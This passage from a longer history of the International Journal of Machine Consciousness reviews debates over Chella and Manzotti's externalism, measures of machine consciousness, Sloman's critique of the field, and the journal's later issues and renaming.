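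Critics had attacked both men's ideas before the journal existed. The collective review of their 2007 book assigned each chapter to one reviewer, and the reviewer of Chella's chapter was unimpressed by his claim that new robots "must show some form of artificial consciousness". Chella wanted robots that could attend to relevant things, choose their own goals and decide how to reach them. According to the reviewer, Lego robots in first-year undergraduate courses could already do this. The reviewer also studied the diagram of Cicerobot's "conscious perception loop" and saw a perception loop, but nothing that justified calling it conscious.

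The complaint about the label is hard to answer, though the Lego comparison is a little unfair. A student's robot doesn't choose its own goals in any interesting sense, but there is no sign that Cicerobot did either. Chella and Manzotti accepted the principle behind the complaint in 2011, when they criticised researchers for giving the boxes in their diagrams suggestive names such as "pain center". They quoted Dennett's remark that such labels are "explanatory debts", meaning that whatever the label names still has to be explained.

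Their best reply about Cicerobot is in the 2011 chapter and has two parts. First, Chella's robots check a whole predicted image, whereas an ordinary feedback loop checks a few quantities, such as position and speed. Second, citing the manifesto, they proposed that the physical basis of a robot's experience would be the causal processes connecting the robot to its surroundings. They did not claim that the rendered images were conscious.

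Comparing whole images makes the loop richer than a thermostat's, but it is still only a perception loop, because a robot can predict an image in detail without feeling anything. The claim about experience therefore depends entirely on externalism, which the collective review had also attacked.

In his chapter, Manzotti reached his externalism by asking people to stop believing in separately existing things and to think of the world as made of processes. The reviewer replied that philosophy works by argument and not "by legislation". By Manzotti's method, one could settle whether God exists by having everybody stop believing in God. The reviewer also thought the view refuted itself, since without separately existing things there would be no Manzotti to have written the chapter. This second objection is much weaker, because someone who thinks that people are processes can say that one of those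 processes wrote the chapter.

The demand for an argument was fair, and Manzotti and Chella eventually supplied one in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* (2018). Suppose a person or a robot is looking at a banana. The experience seems to be of something yellow, long and slightly bent. Nothing inside the body has those properties, but the banana does, so they proposed that the experience *is* the banana. They explained dreams and hallucinations as delayed and reshuffled perception of objects that still have effects on the brain. They also anticipated the objection that a banana looks different to a colour-blind person, and answered that colour is relative to the perceiver's body, just as a car's speed is relative to the observer.

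This is an argument, so the charge of legislation no longer applies. However, it assumes that an experience of something yellow must itself be yellow. Other representations don't work that way. The word "yellow", for example, can be printed in black ink. Someone who thinks experience is a kind of representation can therefore accept that nothing in the brain is yellow without concluding that the experience is in the fruit bowl.

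### The "intermediate level fallacy"

In the same 2018 paper, Manzotti and Chella also attacked most of the research that the journal had set out to collect. They accused the field of a two-step fallacy. A researcher first picks something between ordinary physical processes and consciousness that looks easier to explain, such as a global workspace, integrated information or bodily skill. The researcher then weakens the idea of consciousness until it means little more than the thing chosen. With the global workspace, for example, being conscious comes to mean having information available centrally. They argued that nobody had explained why centrally available information could not be unconscious.

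They made the same charge against embodiment, one of the manifesto's own keywords. Its supporters, they argued, never explain what makes an object a body, and a washing machine would seem to count as one, since it reacts to stimuli, takes things in, processes them and expels them. They blamed the hard problem for the situation, because separating experience from everything else had allowed engineers to work on the functions of consciousness and leave the feeling for later.

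As evidence of failure, Manzotti and Chella wrote that nobody had even claimed to have produced something like a feeling in a machine. They overlooked their own 2007 symposium, where Hesslow and Jirenhed came very close to claiming this for a small robot. But their basic criticism is sound when applied to people who say they have explained experience. The 2008 reviewer had made much the same complaint about Cicerobot, whose loop of prediction and correction is as good an example of an intermediate level as any on Manzotti and Chella's list.

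Their own theory may be open to the same objection. They identify consciousness with the objects that, through a body, cause what the body does. One can ask why those objects should amount to an experience, just as they ask why a workspace should. They could answer that the objects and the experience are identical and that an identity needs no further explanation, but a defender of the global workspace could give the same answer.

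The charge of fallacy also does not apply to an engineer who only wants a better controller, because a self-model that keeps a power station running is useful whether or not the station feels anything. The journal had invited this kind of work in its announcement, which listed it as one of three reasons for pursuing machine consciousness.

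## What did the early volumes publish?

The first issue, dated June 2009, had eleven articles, an editorial and a book review. Aleksander wrote the opening article. Chella, the editor, wrote the editorial, co-wrote the manifesto and reviewed a book by Aleksander. Baars and Franklin had two articles each.

### The first issue and the symposium

Twelve of the issue's eighteen authors also appear on dblp's contents list for the 2007 AAAI symposium, and eight of the eleven articles have at least one symposium author. John Taylor, Anil Seth and Eva Hudlicka, an emotion researcher, wrote the other three.

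The overlap shows where Chella found his authors, but it is weak evidence that the symposium led to the journal. Several of the same people had written for the Agrigento book, and any new journal in such a small field would have started with many of them. Only about a quarter of the symposium's 45 authors wrote for the first issue. Harnad and Sloman, two of its sharpest critics, were not among them.

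Even without them, the issue's contributors disagreed. Baars and Franklin's "Consciousness Is Computational" used the LIDA model to argue for the claim in its title. If the broadcast makes a content conscious, and a program can carry out the broadcast, then a program can make contents conscious. This argument also requires that only the broadcast's pattern of information matters. Chella and Manzotti, in the manifesto printed in the same issue, looked for experience in a robot's physical connections with its surroundings.

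In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum still treat LIDA, the model in Baars and Franklin's article, as an important later architecture in the global workspace tradition. Their own "Conscious Turing Machine" is much simpler because they wanted a bare computational model of consciousness that would work on any hardware, and did not try to model the brain or the rest of cognition.

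The LIDA group was more cautious about feeling in its other article. Franklin, D'Mello, Baars and Ramamurthy called an agent functionally conscious if its control system worked as global workspace theory and the LIDA cycle describe, a definition that would include people, many animals and some software. They suggested giving a robot a stable perceptual field as a step toward phenomenal consciousness. When people turn their heads, the image sweeps across their eyes but the room seems to stay still. A robot that corrected for its own movements in this way would see better, but it is less clear why it would be any closer to feeling something.

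### Simulating consciousness without creating it

Seth defended the weak project in *The strength of weak artificial consciousness* (2009). He proposed using models of brain mechanisms to find "explanatory correlates" of consciousness, which would explain features of the experience they accompany, such as how sights and sounds combine into a single scene.

He granted that strong machine consciousness was possible in principle, but gave two reasons why it was less likely to help biologists. The first is that the reasoning would be circular, because researchers would be using a model to find out what makes a system conscious while claiming that the model was conscious, which they could justify only if they already knew the answer. The second is that researchers who claim their model is conscious can put off comparing it with data indefinitely. If a robot's activity looks nothing like a human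 brain's, its builder can always say that the robot has its own kind of consciousness.

Both reasons are good advice for neuroscientists, but they matter much less to Sanz, who wanted better controllers and didn't need his machines to resemble brains. Seth later became more sceptical about conscious machines. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness is closely tied to life, which would make it unlikely in current kinds of AI systems.

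Ron Chrisley, one of the organisers of the Hertfordshire symposium, wrote about how to describe an experience. In *Synthetic Phenomenology* (2009), he used the term for both describing a robot's own states, which he thought many builders needed to do more, and using a robot to help describe experiences, even if only humans have them.

The second project addresses the difficulty of describing visual experience, since someone glancing at a crowded street sees far more than they have words for. Researchers can inspect a robot's internal states in detail, so they might specify part of what the person sees by pointing to a robot in a matching state. Chrisley and Joel Parthemore had brought a paper on this method to the 2007 symposium. The robot doesn't have to be conscious for the method to work, but someone has to judge whether its state matches the person's experience. The evidence for that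 comes largely from what the person says and does, so the method can make a description more precise without making it easier to check.

Piotr Boltuc, a philosopher at the University of Illinois at Springfield, closed the set of articles with "The Philosophical Issue in Machine Consciousness". He separated functional consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, which he called h-consciousness, with "h" for "hard". White and Tani (2016) describe his thesis as "brain-based" in *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure Essential to Consciousness*. If brains produce h-consciousness, they do so by some mechanism, and people who understood that mechanism could in principle build a machine with h-consciousness.

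Boltuc thus takes the hard problem seriously but still allows for conscious machines. He also doesn't have to accept Baars and Franklin's view, because the mechanism might need living tissue. An artificial kidney really filters blood, but only because it does the right physical work. The weakness of his position is its condition, since people who find the hard problem hard doubt that any account of the brain's mechanisms would reveal which of them produces feeling. They can accept everything Boltuc says and still see no way to start building a conscious machine.

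### Measuring consciousness

The second issue, in December 2009, was a collection of selected papers, according to Conscious Robots' *Second Issue of the International Journal of Machine Consciousness Available* (2009). In one of them, *Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2009) addressed the journal's aim of comparing results by asking whether researchers already agreed on enough to design an interim measure without waiting for a complete theory.

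They began with seven "facts" about consciousness, for example that it comes in degrees, and that conscious content combines several senses. They admitted that some of these were controversial. They then set six requirements for a measure:

- It should apply to any machine, whatever its hardware or software.
- It should not depend on the task the machine performs.
- Existing computers should be able to calculate it in a reasonable time.
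- It should describe a level of consciousness, in words and numbers.
- It should report several dimensions, since a single score would hide too much.
- It should examine a machine's inner workings as well as its behaviour, so that a pre-programmed performance can't fool it.

Among existing measures, the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to assess patients' responsiveness, fails the first two requirements because it is specific to humans. Measures of brain signals fail the first. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, fails the last three because it does not cover lower levels of consciousness and tests only behaviour. Arrabales and his colleagues had designed their own scale, ConsScale, but acknowledged that it rated cognitive abilities and left out feeling.

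They treated Tononi's phi as a possible indicator of phenomenal consciousness but did not apply their third requirement to it. Phi would probably have failed that requirement, because an exact calculation has to consider the different ways of dividing a system into parts, and the number of ways grows extremely fast with the size of the system.

Their solution was to combine tests of behaviour with inspection of the machine, and to concentrate first on the easy problems. They expected functional and phenomenal consciousness to develop together in machines, as they seem to have in animals. If a machine scored highly but didn't behave as a conscious one should, researchers would revise the assumptions behind the measure.

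This is a sensible way to compare what different robots can do. But using it to measure consciousness raises the same disagreement between theories that it was meant to avoid, because someone still has to decide what to look for inside the machine. The proposed correction also relies only on behaviour, which Arrabales and colleagues themselves call indirect evidence, so a machine that behaved perfectly but felt nothing would get a high score and nobody would have a reason to revise anything.

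### Sloman against the field

Chella gave almost the whole of the June 2010 issue to Sloman, one of the field's critics. According to the contents list in Conscious Robots' *Third Issue of the IJMC*, the issue contained an 18-page target article by Sloman, twelve commentaries, and his 42-page response and 53-page background paper. Sloman wrote 113 of the issue's 169 pages.

Sloman's target article, "An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness", was the revised version of his 2007 symposium paper, "Why Some Machines May Need Qualia and How They Can Have Them". He added the background paper after the commentaries made him realise that many of his assumptions were unclear or not widely accepted.

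He thought that "consciousness" doesn't refer to any single thing, so he proposed studying the whole range of possible minds, from bacteria and bees to babies and robots, and asking which designs suit which needs. He believed that attempts to model one phenomenon by itself lead to confusion.

Sloman's best example is introspection, which many people consider a mark of consciousness. A program that checks whether two stored values are equal already uses information about its own state, so on a loose definition almost every program introspects. Sloman therefore described what a more interesting kind would require. Part of the system must monitor the rest while the rest is working. It must describe what it finds at a high level, for example that the system is getting no closer to solving a problem, and keep the description for later use. A system with what he called metamanagement can then act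 on the result, perhaps by giving up or turning its attention elsewhere. An engineer can check for each of these features separately, which nobody can do for "consciousness".

He handled embodiment in the same way. He imagined a bodiless mathematician that cares only about theorems. It gets excited when a proof is nearly complete and anxious when the proof looks flawed, but it never has a toothache. Sloman wrote that he nearly became such a system as an undergraduate, when he spent a week or two mostly lying with his eyes shut, trying to prove a theorem in set theory. Asking whether the mathematician is *really* conscious seemed futile to him. He preferred to say that its design allows, for instance, "consciousness of types C88 and C93".

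Sloman criticized the journal's own community, complaining that most of what he had recently read about machine consciousness ignored all earlier work. He was also surprised to read, in "a recent collection on artificial consciousness", that a robot which only reacts to its surroundings would be helpless if an obstacle blocked its way to a target. He had been teaching students for years how such robots get round obstacles. He didn't name the collection, but Chella and Manzotti's 2007 book is an obvious candidate.

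Five of the twelve commentators had written for the first issue: Aleksander, Taylor, Sanz, Boltuc and Alexei Samsonovich. Roberto Cordeschi's *Which kind of machine consciousness?* (2010) addressed Sloman's complaints about reinvented ideas and unresolvable disputes, with a couple of related examples.

Aleksander called his commentary "Does Sloman Criticise Sloman?", and the target article does contain a tension, because Sloman calls the concept of consciousness worthless for science and then proposes numbered types of it. He could reply that a design defines each numbered type, while the everyday word has no clear definition. But Franklin's group had also defined functional consciousness by a design. Sloman can object only that they studied one design when they should have compared many, so it was fair for Elizabeth Irvine to ask in her title, "How Alternative Is the Alternative?"

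The philosopher Catherine Legg mostly agreed with Sloman. In *Engineering Philosophy*, she compared his method to designing a coffee-maker. Nobody can work out the best design by thought alone, or just by collecting facts about coffee. A designer has to build some machines and learn how the water temperature, the grind and the parts affect each other. Along the way, designers come up with new concepts, such as "espresso". Legg thought concepts of mind might improve in the same way. She expected Chalmers to say that Sloman had begged the question by assuming that a complete account of abilities leaves nothing out, but she couldn't see what further question there could be.

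Sloman titled the online tutorial he made to go with the background paper "Why the 'hard' problem of consciousness is easy and the 'easy' problem hard", which sums up his answer to Chalmers. He thinks the difficult work is explaining perception, learning and self-monitoring, including the self-monitoring that leads people to talk about qualia.

Legg's main doubt was about Sloman's test, in which a single robot design must be able to produce both believers in qualia and sceptics. She wondered whether philosophers' disagreements come from the design of their minds or from accidents such as where they went to graduate school. The target article partly addresses this. Sloman wanted robots with the same initial design to reach opposite views after different histories, including different studies, so graduate school could be one of the causes. But the more the robots' views depend on their schooling,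 the less the test reveals about minds. A design that could learn any doctrine from a persuasive teacher might pass without having anything inside it that resembles qualia. Sloman rules this out by requiring the robots to notice suitable facts about themselves first, and this requirement is the part of the test that needs the most work.

### Special issues and books

The journal continued to rely on conferences and debates. According to Conscious Robots, the December 2010 issue was a special issue on brain-inspired cognitive architectures, with papers selected from a conference on that subject. In 2011, volume 3 included a computational model of machine consciousness by Janusz Starzyk and Dilip Prasad. It also included an exchange about a book by Murray Shanahan, similar to the Sloman exchange but smaller. Franklin compared Shanahan's version of global workspace theory with LIDA, and the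 computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote a more critical review. Shanahan replied to his reviewers in *Embodiment and the inner life* (2011).

The first issue of volume 4, in 2012, was about mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer by scanning the brain and running a detailed model of it. Kaj Sotala contributed two papers. In "Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds", he surveyed ways a digital mind might outdo humans, such as by running on faster hardware, rewriting its own algorithms, and making copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. In the other, he and Harri Valpola considered connecting several brains until they merged into one mind, perhaps through an artificial extension of the cortex.

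Sotala's list of advantages doesn't depend on whether digital minds feel anything, since a fast, copyable mind would have the same abilities either way. But the hard problem matters in practice to anyone thinking of being uploaded, because if the computer model feels nothing, the procedure ends the person's experience even though it preserves their behaviour.

The other 2012 issue covered more familiar topics, with papers from a symposium at the British AI society's 2011 convention in York. The symposium's call for papers, in Moral Machines' *Second Call For Papers* (2010), invited work on how machines might model themselves and integrate information. It defined the field as creating artefacts that "have, or model" characteristics associated with consciousness, which included both the strong and weak projects.

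Volume 6, in 2014, was the last under the original name. According to PhilArchive's listing, its first issue was entirely about two books, one by Haikonen and one by Aleksander and Helen Morton, with ten commentaries and the authors' replies. The second had five articles, including one by Michael Graziano and Taylor Webb on the theory that consciousness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Publication then stopped for more than five years. Some of the discussion continued elsewhere, for example in the American Philosophical Association's newsletter *Philosophy and Computers* (2016), which Boltuc edited and which published papers by Chrisley, Sloman and Manzotti. The journal returned in 2020 with volume 7, as the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*. World Scientific's *Aims & Scope* page now includes the ethics and social impact of consciousness research,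 alongside robots with "functional consciousness" and machine models of biological consciousness. In November 2025, World Scientific still listed Chella as editor-in-chief. It listed Ryota Kanai, of the Japanese company Araya, as a board member, though one online reference names him as the editor.
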